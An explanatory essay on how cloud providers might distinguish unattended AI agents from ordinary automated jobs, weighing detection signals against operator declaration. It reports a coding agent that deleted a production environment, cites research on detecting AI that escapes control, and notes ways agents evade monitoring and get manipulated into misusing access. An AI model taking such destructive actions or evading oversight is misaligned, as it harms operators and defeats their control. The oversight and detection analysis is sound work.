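# Telling unattended AI agents apart from ordinary automated cloud workloads

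## Automated cloud jobs, AI agents and what a provider can see

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A provider, which may be a giant such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or a small hosting firm, owns the machines. An operator, the provider's customer, pays for time on them and decides what they run. Much of this work, such as backups, software builds and nightly reports, has run unattended for decades. In the last few years, operators have also begun running AI agents this way. An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out.

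Some people now propose that providers should have duties toward agents that run unattended, meaning without a person's involvement. Any such duty requires a way to tell these agents apart from the other automated work on the same machines. One view is that providers can recognise agents from technical signals, another is that operators should declare them, and a third is that agents need no category of their own. All three views depend on how the jobs work and how much of them a provider can observe.

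### Jobs that run with nobody present

The oldest kind is the cron job. Cron is a small program, common on Unix-like servers, that runs commands at the times listed in a table. One line in that table can start a script that copies a database to a storage service at 02:00 every night. If the copy fails, the script may try again or send an email, but nobody watches it run.

A continuous-integration build starts when a programmer submits a change to a shared code base, rather than on a schedule. A server fetches the code, downloads the libraries it depends on, compiles everything, runs the tests and reports whether they passed. The programmer is usually doing something else by the time the build finishes. Builds are also among the messier workloads on a cloud machine, because they open many connections, start shells (the programs that accept typed commands) and run code that strangers wrote.

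Bots run continuously and act over a network. For example, a crawler fetches pages for a search engine, and a trading program places an order when a price crosses a limit. Batch processes work through accumulated items, such as a month of invoices, and then stop. The smallest unit is the event-triggered function, a short piece of code that the operator uploads and links to an event, such as a file arriving in storage. The provider runs the code each time the event occurs, often for less than a second, and charges only for that time.

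In all of these jobs, the code fixes the steps. The jobs can still be complex and unpredictable. A backup script can branch (if the disk is nearly full, delete the oldest copy), and a trading bot can badly surprise its owner. But somebody wrote each branch before the job started, and a patient reader of the code could list what the job can do. An ordinary automated workload is a job that runs without a person and takes its steps from its code.

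### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so an ordinary program around it has to carry out actions such as opening a file or restarting a server. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company laptops, defines an agent by what the software does. It reaches a language model, either over a network or on the same machine. It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell, the file system or a browser.

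An agent might be given the task of repairing a web server that has stopped responding. The agent's program first assembles a text containing the task, the recent log and a description of the available tools, in this case a single tool that runs commands. It sends this text to a model API, the network interface through which software reaches a hosted model. The reply may be a plain answer, but at this stage it is more likely to be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The tool call might contain the command that reports free disk space. The program, not the model, runs that command, with whatever permissions the operator gave the program. The program adds the result, which shows that the disk is full, to the end of the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which then proposes a search for the largest files. Later rounds might delete old logs and then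 restart the server. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or when the program reaches a limit that its author set.

Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. Yet the difference in code between an agent and a scheduled script is slight. In simplified form, this script uses a model and is not an agent:

```
summary = ask_model("Summarise this log", log)
send_email(summary)
```

This one is:

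```
history = ["Find the fault in this log and repair it", log]
repeat:
    reply = ask_model(history)
    if reply contains no command: stop
    result = run(reply.command)
    add reply and result to history
```

A usable version of the agent needs a tool description and some error handling, but not much more. Canale and Soulis describe a working agent as "a few dozen lines of Python" with no installer, and note that it may run for only a few seconds. The same line in the cron table can start either an ordinary script or an agent. An operator can swap one for the other by editing a text file, without changing the server, the schedule or the customer account.

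### What the provider sees at each level of service

How much of this reaches the provider depends on what the operator has bought. The most basic product is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others and runs whatever software the operator installs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, used interviews and privacy policies to work out what providers already collect. Providers hold the customer's name, payment details and IP addresses. They also record the hardware requested and the hours of use for billing, and measure things like power consumption and network load for maintenance. By design, they "cannot typically retain or inspect" the customer's code and data.

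That paper is about clusters of thousands of specialised chips, where the pattern of resource use can reveal that a customer is training a large model. The method transfers poorly to a small server whose agent calls a model hosted elsewhere, because the heavy computing happens on other machines and the server's bill looks like any other customer's. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) point out that such an agent can run from a consumer laptop with an internet connection.

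The provider can still see network metadata, such as which addresses the machine contacted, when, and how much data moved. Each round of an agent's loop sends a request to the model. Bollinger and colleagues observe that when this request goes to a known model provider, it produces name lookups and connection patterns that someone outside the machine can in principle see. The cron table, the script and the commands it runs all stay inside the machine, and recording them requires privileged access to it.

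Providers hold more information about jobs on managed container and function services than about jobs on virtual machines. A container is a program packaged with the libraries it needs. The operator hands over this package, called an image, and the provider stores it with its settings, starts it and restarts it after a crash. The provider may also hold the trigger. The entry that starts a job at 02:00 can be a record in the provider's scheduler, whereas on a virtual machine it sits in the operator's own cron table. The provider also knows how long each run lasted and, if the operator uses its logging service, stores whatever the program printed.

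A provider can hold customer data without giving its staff a way to read it. In its published account of "operator access", meaning access by its own staff, AWS lists its function service, Lambda, and its managed container service, EKS, among the products that give staff no technical means of access to customer data. Automated systems do the administration instead. This is the company's description of its own design, and it covers only access by people. AWS's software still has to handle the customer's code to run the service.

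The managed agent runtime, one level up, is a product that a provider builds specifically to host agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes how closely a provider can monitor such a runtime. A watcher process collects information on the programs, scripts and libraries in the running workload, and software analyses Bash and Python code for signs that it is malicious. Other detectors check audit logs and the agent's printed output. Events that trigger an alarm include a program starting a shell when it does not normally do so and an agent scanning a network for open ports. The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so a very short run might end before it has collected anything.

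These detectors look for attacks, though, and none of them determines whether a workload is an agent. Google Cloud can assume a workload is an agent because the operator chose a product for agents, but the same operator could have run the same few dozen lines of code on a bare virtual machine.

The company that sells the model API has the fullest view of the loop. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that a company serving a model can by default see all of its inputs and outputs. For the repair agent, the inputs are the task, the tool description, the log and the result of each command, and the outputs are the commands. A model provider could follow the repair round by round, but it could not see the server. It learns what a command did only from the text that the program sends back, which may not be enough to tell a live system from a test copy.

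Cloud companies often sell access to models as well as machines; Canale and Soulis mention Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock. If an operator buys both from one company, that company has the server's billing and network records as well as the text the agent exchanges with the model. It may not be allowed to combine them, and contracts can limit whether it keeps the text at all. Chan and colleagues found providers offering business customers a model API without logging of inputs or outputs. Some combined this with real-time monitoring, which checks text for abuse as it passes and need not store it, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. If the operator buys the model from a different company, the cloud provider sees only metadata.

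### What encryption and isolation keep from the provider

Traffic between a server and a model API is normally encrypted with TLS, the standard for web connections, so the company that carries it cannot read the log or the commands inside. The company can see the destination address, but Canale and Soulis give several reasons why that address may not identify a model. Many APIs sit behind content-delivery networks, which serve unrelated websites from the same addresses. Aggregators resell many companies' models under one name, and a relay can offer a provider's API under any domain its owner picks. The opening message of a TLS connection usually includes the site's name, but a newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides it. An operator can also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone may download, on the rented machine. No model traffic then crosses the network, although a capable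 model needs a bigger machine, which shows on the bill.

Encryption protects data as it leaves the machine, while isolation protects the data inside. AWS states in its Nitro server documentation that no system or person can log in to the host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or access data on its encrypted disks, and that even its most privileged employees cannot bypass these restrictions.

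Google Cloud sells a service, VM Threat Detection, that inspects running virtual machines. According to Google Cloud, it works from the hypervisor, the software layer that creates and manages virtual machines. On projects with the service enabled, it periodically scans a machine's memory, without pausing the machine, for cryptocurrency miners and for rootkits, which are malware that hides in the core of an operating system. Google Cloud does not claim that the service finds AI agents, but it shows that how far to isolate customers' machines is a design decision, which companies have made differently. If a rule required providers to inspect running machines, Google would have to extend an existing product, while AWS would have to undo its isolation guarantee.

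### Four jobs at 02:00

Suppose that four jobs start at 02:00 on identical rented servers.

- **Job A** is a backup script. It copies a database to storage and stops.
- **Job B** sends the day's log to a model API and emails the summary, in fixed steps.
- **Job C** lets a model read the log and choose repair commands, which the program runs until the fault is gone.
- **Job D** is job C with an engineer who approves each command from home before it runs.

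Jobs A and B are ordinary automated workloads. A model writes the text of job B's email but doesn't determine what happens next. Jobs C and D are agents, and job C is clearly unattended. Whether the engineer's approvals make job D attended depends on what kind of involvement counts, since she may study each command or approve it with little attention.

The billing records could be the same for all four jobs. Network metadata distinguishes job A, which never contacts a model. Job B contacts a model once, and job C contacts one as many times as the repair takes, though it too may send only one request on a night when the log shows no fault. If the company that rents out the servers also sells the model API, and its contract lets it read the text, it can tell B from C by the tool calls. It still might not be able to tell C from D, because the operator's program handles the approval after the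 model proposes a command and before the command runs, so the text that reaches the model can be identical in both cases. The only remaining differences are a delay and perhaps a connection to the messaging service that carries the engineer's answer.

People want to tell job C from job A because the two fail in different ways. A faulty backup script can destroy data, but someone who read its code closely could have seen how. Job C can run a command that nobody had considered, when nobody is watching. Chan and colleagues worry about speed, because an agent with no human in the loop may take several consequential actions before anyone notices. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which an AWS coding agent with a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Some proposals would give providers duties toward unattended agents,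 because providers know who pays for the machine and, as *Governing Through the Cloud* points out, can already cut off a customer's account. Limiting such a duty to jobs like C would avoid covering a vast number of harmless backups, but someone would have to know which of the four servers was running job C.

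## The view that providers can recognise agents from technical signals

One view is that providers can identify agents using only evidence that their own systems collect, so identification does not depend on operators being honest or organised. Rozen (2026), in *AI Workload Discovery*, argues that labels attached by developers miss workloads that teams deployed in a hurry or attackers installed. Rozen heads ARMO, which sells detection tools, so his post is partly a sales pitch. But the weakness he describes would affect any scheme that relied on operators to report their own agents.

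### What an outside observer could detect

Bollinger and colleagues make the fullest case for recognising agents from technical signals. During twelve weeks in Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, they used only public or nearly public information, which made their task harder than a cloud provider's. They reviewed the literature on open-source investigation, cyber threats, AI safety and technology governance, and interviewed 14 practitioners on condition of anonymity. They list twelve observable traces and rate each for feasibility and detection value.

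They sort agents into four configurations, because the location of the model and the tools determines who can see what.

- A **cloud-hosted enterprise agent** runs inside an environment that the organisation manages. An outsider sees almost nothing unless someone leaves a dashboard or a log file exposed.
- An **agent embedded in a vendor's online product** leaves detailed records with the vendor, while each customer sees only its own part.
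- A **hybrid agent** runs its tools on hardware that the organisation controls and sends every reasoning step to a hosted model, so its normal operation produces network traffic to a model company.
- A **fully local agent** runs the model on the operator's own hardware too, and leaves almost no external trace.

Job C's traces most resemble those of the hybrid agent, which has its tools on one machine and its model on another, but they are only a partial match.

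Bollinger and colleagues rate traffic to model endpoints as medium feasibility and high value, and call it the most reliable structural detection point now available. That ranking relies heavily on one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, who described such monitoring as "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". They rate continuous activity at a pace no human could sustain as low value, because an agent can easily imitate office hours. One of their examples is an agent that submitted code changes for 56 hours without a break. The more basic problem for a cloud provider is that continuous activity distinguishes machines from people, not agents from other programs such as backup scripts, which also run through the night.

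The ratings assume an observer outside the cloud company. For example, Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected external connections as low for such an observer, but high for someone with regulatory access to the data. A provider already holds many of the network records that an outside investigator would have to request, so the ratings probably understate how easily it could monitor model traffic. The value ratings are harder to apply to providers because they rate how useful a trace is for finding a system that has gone out of control, and a trace that is useful for that may not distinguish a repair agent from a program that writes summaries.

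All of this remains expert judgement. Bollinger and colleagues state that nobody has validated their framework on real incidents, because there are no confirmed ones. Their interviewees also disagreed. A software engineer called it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and humans who use the same devices and channels. A security engineer said that years of attempts to flag odd server behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that lists of known patterns, compiled by people, had worked better. This second objection supports using model traffic as a signal, since a list of known model endpoints is one of those lists.

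### Model access as a bottleneck

Model traffic has a high rating because an agent that depends on a frontier model has to send every reasoning step to one of the few companies that run such models at scale. According to the cybersecurity director, running a frontier model takes at least eight to sixteen GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, and some designs take seventy-two or more. An agent can change its schedule, its tools and even its server, but it still needs the model. Bollinger and colleagues expect this dependence to grow because models increasingly gain ability from extra computing at the time of use, which sends more traffic through the same few companies.

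Developers can also intervene at this bottleneck. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when customers reach its model only through an API: block particular users, limit the number of requests, remove features, prohibit certain uses or withdraw the model. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an hourly cap on requests stops home-made agents a few minutes into each hour, and the agents become practical only after the company raises the cap. O'Brien, Ee and Williams restrict their argument to models behind an API, and say these measures are largely unenforceable for models whose files anyone can download.

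The hardware argument is somewhat weaker for rented servers. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees had consumer machines in mind when they doubted that agents would soon run on local models. One said that models on hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart". A cloud customer can avoid that limit by renting eight GPUs by the hour, but this leaves a different trace. Rozen points out that a GPU request, or a very large model file attached to a container, reliably reveals a server that runs a model. An agent that calls a hosted model needs only a few hundred megabytes of memory and no special chip. So an operator who wants a capable model must usually either contact a company that hosts one or rent conspicuous hardware, though one who can manage with a small model may need to do neither.

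The larger difficulty is that many other programs, including chat services, translation programs and job B, send requests to the same companies. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate developers now produce so much of this traffic that volume alone is not a reliable signal. The bottleneck argument supports the claim that an agent using a hosted model must contact that model, but not the claim that any program contacting a model is an agent.

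### Connections to model APIs

These connections are the only strong signal available at the most basic level of service, the bare virtual machine. Before a program contacts a model API, it normally looks up the API's domain name, and many customers use the cloud company's own lookup service (a resolver) for this. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* describes how GuardDuty, an optional threat-detection service, analyses these lookups from a separate stream of data, so the customer does not have to set up any logging. GuardDuty cannot access the lookups if the operator replaces AWS's default resolver with another.

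An IP address can suggest that a connection is going to Anthropic even if the provider never saw the domain name. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists fixed ranges on which the company receives connections, including two blocks that together hold about 1,500 IPv4 addresses. This does not work when the same model is reached through the version of Anthropic's platform offered on AWS, which receives connections on AWS's own address ranges, according to *IP 地址*, the Chinese edition of the page. The provider would then need the domain name, which is still distinctive.

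Someone also has to maintain the list. The catalogue that Canale and Soulis built for their laptop detector has 184 entries, covering model developers, resellers and companies that host open-weight models. Eight of the entries also serve traffic unrelated to AI, so the detector treats a connection to them as weak evidence. An earlier version lacked Anthropic's range in the newer IPv6 format, which Canale and Soulis cite as an example of how quickly such a list goes out of date.

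Rozen claims that a container making regular connections to a well-known model API is an AI workload "with probability approaching certainty". This is plausible for an endpoint that serves only models. But his category of AI workloads is broad enough to include programs that only retrieve documents for a model to use, and Job B also belongs in it. A connection to a model API is strong evidence that a program uses a model, but it doesn't indicate whether the model decides what happens next.

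### A reply followed by an action

The agent's loop produces network requests separated by pauses, a pattern that a provider can observe even on a virtual machine. Experiments on encrypted traffic suggest that the way a model's reply arrives, piece by piece, is also partly recognisable. Canale and Soulis suggest that a better detector could measure the interval between the end of a reply and the start of the next command, though they did not build one. An ordinary program can produce much the same pattern. For example, software that sorts support tickets with a model sends one ticket, receives a category, files the ticket and sends the next, in steps that a programmer fixed beforehand.

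Someone who controls the operating system can go beyond timing and trace which model reply led to which action. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that does this with eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the core of the operating system. The tool intercepts the text that a program exchanges with a model, which encryption would hide from anyone watching the network, and records what the program asks the operating system to do.

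Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, found that such tools lose the connection when an action happens later or in an unrelated process. For example, if an agent adds a command to the cron table and exits, nothing in the process tree links the command to the model when cron later runs it. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to every process, file and network connection that the exchange affects, so it can trace a delayed action back to the reply that caused it. Bao and colleagues report an average slowdown of less than 8 per cent.

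This signal comes closer than any other to the definition of an agent, in which a model's output determines what the software does. But the label alone would not separate job B from job C, because in job B it would travel from the model's reply to the connection that sends the email. A detector would need another rule to check whether the machine had executed the model's text or only passed it along. Both tools were designed to explain the actions of agents that somebody is already observing, rather than to find unknown agents among other workloads.

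Access is the main obstacle, since on a virtual machine the provider cannot install such a tool without the operator's help. On a managed container service, the provider may run the operating system beneath the containers and could in principle add one, but the provider would then be reading text that its customer had encrypted.

### Shells and tool servers

The processes on a machine form a tree, since processes start other processes. In an agent's tree, a Python or Node.js program often starts a shell, because running shell commands is the most flexible tool a model can have. A provider can see the tree if it monitors running containers or hosts the agent in a managed runtime.

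Rozen says that one version of this pattern, in which an agent starts a second Python process to run code the model has written, does not occur in Python workloads without agents. That seems too strong. Canale and Soulis list several ordinary programs that start shells or run unfamiliar code, including test runners, build systems and the command that installs JavaScript packages. An administrator's script that calls a Microsoft service and then runs commands also looks similar. Some agents never start a shell, because their tools edit files or fetch web pages within the same process.

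The libraries a process has loaded are a related clue. Rozen regards a program with an agent framework in memory as unambiguously an agent. But developers can use such a framework to run fixed steps because it is convenient, as the author of job B might. A home-made agent of a few dozen lines may also load no framework.

Tool servers are more specific to agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way for an agent to discover and call tools offered by another program. Its messages have recognisable names for listing the available tools and for calling one. Rozen says that a network monitor can identify this traffic without decrypting it. But encryption would hide the message names, leaving only the pattern of connections. Canale and Soulis add that an agent often starts its tool server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages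 with it directly, in which case these messages don't cross the network. A provider that monitors processes could still see the command that started the server.

A running tool server shows that someone has prepared tools for a model to use, but not that an agent is using them unattended. A programmer might be using them from a code editor, or an automated test might be checking that the server responds correctly. Job C has no tool server, because its only tool is part of its own program.

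### Destinations and spending

An agent that researches a question may contact websites that nobody anticipated, and different ones on each run, while a script usually contacts the same few services every night. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees said that connections to previously unused services within a short time were among the more visible signs of an agent misusing its access. The provider can easily collect this signal from the network records of any virtual machine. However, the signal also flags every search crawler and many software builds, which download code from wherever its authors published it. It also misses job C, which can repair a web server all night while contacting only the model.

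A company that sells model calls can see how much its customers spend on them, and so can a cloud company that resells the calls on its own bill. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate 5 million tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's output) in a day, at a cost of about $75. But an ordinary program that translates a product catalogue could easily spend more.

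How spending changes over time may be more informative than the total. An agent of the kind described earlier resends its whole history with each request, so the amount of text it submits grows during a task and drops when a new one begins. Job B submits one log each night, and its cost depends on the log's length. But an ordinary chat service shows the same growth as an agent, because it resends the conversation each time the user sends a message. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that distinguishing an agent's financial traces from those of other automated traffic is a significant and little-researched problem.

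### Tool definitions in the request

A company that serves the model can check the list of tools that an agent's program may attach to each request. If the list includes a tool for running shell commands, the program has offered the model a way to act on a machine. If the next request contains the result of a tool call, the model has called a tool and the program has returned the result at least once. These signs are stronger evidence that a model is choosing actions than anything visible in network traffic or billing records.

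The signal is strongest when one company both hosts the workload and serves the model. That company could match a tool call to the account and server that sent the request, then check whether the server contacted the service named in the tool call. The contractual limits on reading the text and combining records would still apply.

Ordinary software also sends tool definitions. A programmer who wants the model's answer in fixed fields, such as a date and an amount, may define a tool with those fields and never connect it to anything. Job B could format its summary this way. An agent can also work without tool definitions, because its program can instruct the model to write a command in plain text, then extract the command and run it. The company would have to read and interpret the exchange to notice that kind of agent.

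### The signals applied to the four jobs

The table shows what each signal would reveal about the four jobs on a night when the log contains a fault.

| Signal | Job A: backup | Job B: fixed summary | Job C: unattended repair | Job D: repair with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to a model API | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated replies followed by actions | No | No | Yes | Yes, with longer pauses |
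| Shell in the process tree | Likely | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Tool server | No | No | No | No |
| Changing destinations | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Spending on model calls | None | One request | Several growing requests | Several growing requests |
| Tool definitions in the request | No | Only for formatting | Yes | Yes |

Bollinger and colleagues rank traffic to a model API highest among the signals. This traffic rules out job A but doesn't distinguish between the other three, because it shows only that a job uses a model, not that it is an agent. Using a shell doesn't identify an agent on its own either, since job A may well be a shell script.

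Canale and Soulis get further by combining the two signals. Their rule flags a process that contacts a model and also has a shell or a similar program among its children or grandchildren. It would flag jobs C and D but not job A, and it would flag job B only if that script sent its email through a shell. They have tried the rule only in a small test on one Windows workstation, and a cloud provider would need to see inside the machine to apply it.

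The rule's result can also change from night to night. When the log contains no fault, job C's traffic and processes can look like job B's, although the model was still free to act. A provider judging by behaviour would have to watch the job over many runs, which is impossible if the agent runs only once. The tool definitions would still distinguish the two jobs when there is no fault, but only for a company that can read the request.

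None of the signals reliably separates job C from job D, because a slow command or an overloaded model API can cause the same delay as waiting for the engineer's approval. At best, providers can use technical signals to identify agents, but they can't reliably tell whether anyone is attending to them.

### Local models and intermediaries

The evidence is weaker when an agent doesn't contact a well-known model API directly. Many companies send all their model requests through a gateway, their own server that controls costs and keeps records. The provider then sees the agent's machine contact an internal address, and the gateway appears to be the only program using a model. The model requests from jobs B and C would merge into a single stream. Resellers and relays also hide the model behind another name, though a detector can still recognise the resellers and relays on its list.

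Operators have ordinary reasons for such arrangements, so using one is not a sign of concealment. Requests are also easy to reroute; Canale and Soulis note that most agent software lets the user do this by editing one setting. Their detector reads that setting from inside the machine, where a provider renting out a bare server cannot look.

If a customer runs a local model on a bare server, the provider's only evidence may be a GPU on the bill, and customers also rent GPUs for video rendering and scientific simulation. On a managed container service, the provider might recognise the software that runs the model. Like a connection to a model API, this would show that the customer uses a model, but not what the model is allowed to do.

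## The view that operators should declare their agents

The strongest argument for declaration is that the operator decides, when setting up a job, whether a model chooses the actions and whether a person is involved, while the provider can only guess. On a quiet night, jobs B and C can look the same from outside, and no technical signal reliably separates job C from job D. But whoever wrote or installed the program knows whether the model's reply goes into an email or into a shell, and whether an engineer has to approve each command first.

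A declaration also covers agents that leave few signals, such as one that runs once for ten seconds, sits behind a company gateway or uses a model on its own machine. The provider does not have to read a workload's memory or decrypt its traffic, so AWS could accept declarations now and keep its isolation guarantee.

But the operator is often a company, and the engineer who adds a line to the cron table may not tell the colleague who manages the cloud account. Rozen's complaint about missing labels concerns these deployments. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, advises companies' in-house lawyers to make an inventory of all their agentic tools, which suggests that many companies do not have one. A company may also buy software without noticing that it contains an agent. Even a well-informed operator needs to know what the question means. Job D's operator knows that an engineer taps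 "approve" at 02:00, but not whether a rule would count that as involvement.

### Declaring a machine or an identity

In the simplest mechanism, the provider asks an operator who starts a server or uploads a container image whether a language model will choose actions there and whether a person will approve them. The provider stores the answer with the account and can set conditions based on it, such as requiring a telephone number that someone must answer at night.

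Declaration suits some cloud products better than others. An operator who changes an event-triggered function normally uploads new code, so the provider can ask again at that point whether the function runs an agent. On a virtual machine, the operator's answer describes the machine, while the agent is a few dozen lines of code that may be added years later. An operator who replaces job A with job C makes the old answer false without deploying anything the provider would notice.

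A workload identity attaches the declaration to the program instead. It is an account that a program, rather than a person, uses to reach the provider's other services. When the backup script starts, it obtains a token, a string of characters that proves its identity, and sends it with each request to the storage service. The service checks what that identity may do and can log the request under it. A provider could offer a separate type of identity for agents. The operator would then run job C under an agent identity and job A under an ordinary one, and the logs would show which type of identity each action came from.

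Google Cloud already has a detector that raises an alarm when an identity associated with an agent is used to look up its own permissions, and rates the event as more severe if the request was unauthorised. But the provider can see an agent's identity only when the agent uses it. Job C deletes old logs and restarts a server on its own machine, which requires no token, so its repairs would not appear in the provider's records under any identity.

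A record under an agent's identity does not prove that the agent acted. El lado del mal's *Cómo desplegar Zero Trust para Agentes IA en Cloudflare (2)* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, summarises the risks that NIST, the American standards institute, sees in giving software its own identity. Software often logs in with a single key where a person would need a second proof of identity. An attacker may persuade an agent to do something the attacker has no right to do, or steal the agent's credentials and pose as it. The post concludes that something outside the agent must be able to verify its identity, because a model cannot protect its own identity.

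### Choosing a runtime built for agents

An operator who deploys to a managed agent runtime declares the agent by choosing that product. This helps the provider decide which behaviour to treat as suspicious. The events that Google Cloud looks for in its runtime include a workload starting a code compiler or deleting data in bulk. Build servers routinely compile code, and many maintenance scripts delete old files every night, so the same detectors would raise many false alarms if a provider ran them on every machine it rents out. Even inside the runtime, an agent that writes software may have good reason to start a compiler.

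Google Cloud says this monitoring processes its data in memory and keeps none of it unless it finds an incident. That limits the intrusion for operators who choose the runtime. It also means the service keeps no general history of what an agent did, so anyone investigating later would need other logs.

Providers can also make such a product attractive enough that operators choose it without a rule requiring it. *Building the agentic cloud* (Lu and Wang, 2026) describes Cloudflare's Sandboxes, isolated environments in which an agent has a shell, files and background processes. Outgoing requests can pass through a separate program that adds passwords and keys and enforces the developer's rules, so the agent can use a service without holding the credentials for it. Operators who worry about an agent leaking credentials therefore have their own reason to move it to a Sandbox.

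The label is still imprecise. Job B would run well in a sandbox, and job C may stay on a bare virtual machine because it already works there.

### How signed agents work

Operators can declare an agent to the websites it visits by signing its requests. In May 2025, Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for many websites, announced Web Bot Auth, a signing method that uses a pair of mathematically linked keys.

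1. The company that runs the agent's browser keeps one key private and publishes the other.
2. For each web request, the company's software uses the private key to compute a signature over selected parts of the request, then adds the signature to the request.
3. The website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature with the public key.

If the check succeeds, somebody with the private key signed the request, and nobody has altered the signed parts since.

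Lee, in *The age of agents*, describes the "signed agents" class that Cloudflare built on this method. An end user, rather than a single company, generally directs the agent. The infrastructure or remote browsing platform that the agent uses signs its requests, rather than the model or the user. Cloudflare validates the signatures and requires the agent to comply with its policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

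Cloudflare already had a class called "verified bots", for helpful bots that are open about who they are and what they do, such as GPTBot, which collects web pages for OpenAI. Verified bots can also use signatures, but they differ from signed agents in who directs the traffic. In Lee's example, Cloudflare's Browser Rendering, a browser that customers control remotely, counts as a signed agent. URL Scanner, which uses Browser Rendering to inspect web addresses, counts as a verified bot because its owner directs it and it has its own signature.

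This boundary differs from the one that hosting duties would need. If job C fetched a repair guide from a website, a model would choose that step with nobody present, but the company that owns the server would be directing the traffic. That puts job C closer to URL Scanner than to ChatGPT agent. A customer of a remote browser, on the other hand, might use it to run a fixed script. Lee describes no check on whether a model is choosing the steps.

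Job C might also fail to qualify for either list. According to Agent Community's critical blog post *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, operators must apply, meet the policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes entries whose traffic stops. That may suit a large crawler, but a repair agent that needs the web on three nights a year would probably drop off the list.

### What a signature proves

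A valid signature shows which key holder vouches for a request. Without one, a website has to rely on the name that a visitor gives for itself. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen describe payment schemes from Visa and Mastercard that use Web Bot Auth to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots.

A person may be controlling the browser when it sends a signed request. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that control of a browsing session often passes from a human to an agent and back, as when a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant. A platform that signs everything its browser sends would sign both parts of such a session. Agents can also send unsigned requests, because signing is voluntary. A home-made agent that fetches a page with one line of Python sends an unsigned request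 unless its author adds code to sign it.

Signatures are also of little use to the provider that rents out the server, because they travel inside the encrypted connection between the agent and the website. Cloudflare can read them because it receives those connections on the website's behalf, but the server provider only carries the traffic. The provider would learn of a signature only if it ran the signing service itself, for example as part of a remote browser it sells.

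### Trusted Agent Delegation

A signature identifies the agent's company but not the customer using the agent. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, proposed a framework to fill that gap, called Trusted Agent Delegation. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide users from the sites the agents visit. Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the proposal concentrates on agents hosted away from the user's own device, which makes it more relevant to cloud providers than most work on web traffic. In the proposal, "operator" means the company that runs such an agent as a service.

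Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's illustration of a personal assistant called Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through Ezra, its only option is to ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The framework would let a site ask for more information about the client, at one of four levels.

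- **Nothing.** The site receives no identifier and can judge only the agent.
- **Session.** The site can link the requests of one session and block that session alone.
- **Account.** A stable identifier links the same user's requests across sessions.
- **Unique.** A third party supplies an identifier that follows the user everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID. Sites would reserve this for high-risk actions.

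When a site reports an abusive user, the agent's operator must act, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it verifies an operator. Consumers seem to expect something similar. Biometric Update cites a survey by SEON, a fraud-prevention firm, in which 65 per cent of respondents said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud.

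The proposal's backers are still forming a working group. They want to take the problems to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but have given no timetable. Both companies would gain commercially, since Cloudflare sells controls for automated traffic and World ID would qualify for the highest level.

None of the four levels shows whether the user is watching. Even the "unique" level establishes only that a particular person is behind the agent, who may be asleep while it shops. The rule about acting on complaints would transfer to hosting more easily. A provider that receives a complaint about a server already knows which customer pays for it and could require that customer to deal with the problem. But the provider could do the same for a badly behaved crawler, and in neither case would it need to know whether the program was an agent.

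### The AI AGENT Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), would give declaration a legal basis, but only for agents that act for users on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

The bill, a U.S. Senate discussion draft of June 2026, defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition is based on permission and mentions neither a language model nor the absence of a person. A fixed script that renews a customer's subscriptions could therefore qualify, while job C would not, because it has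 no platform user behind it. *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from the Office of Senator Warner, describes AI agents more broadly, as systems that act with minimal human oversight. Under that description, they can act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives", and the second half of that phrase would describe a backup script.

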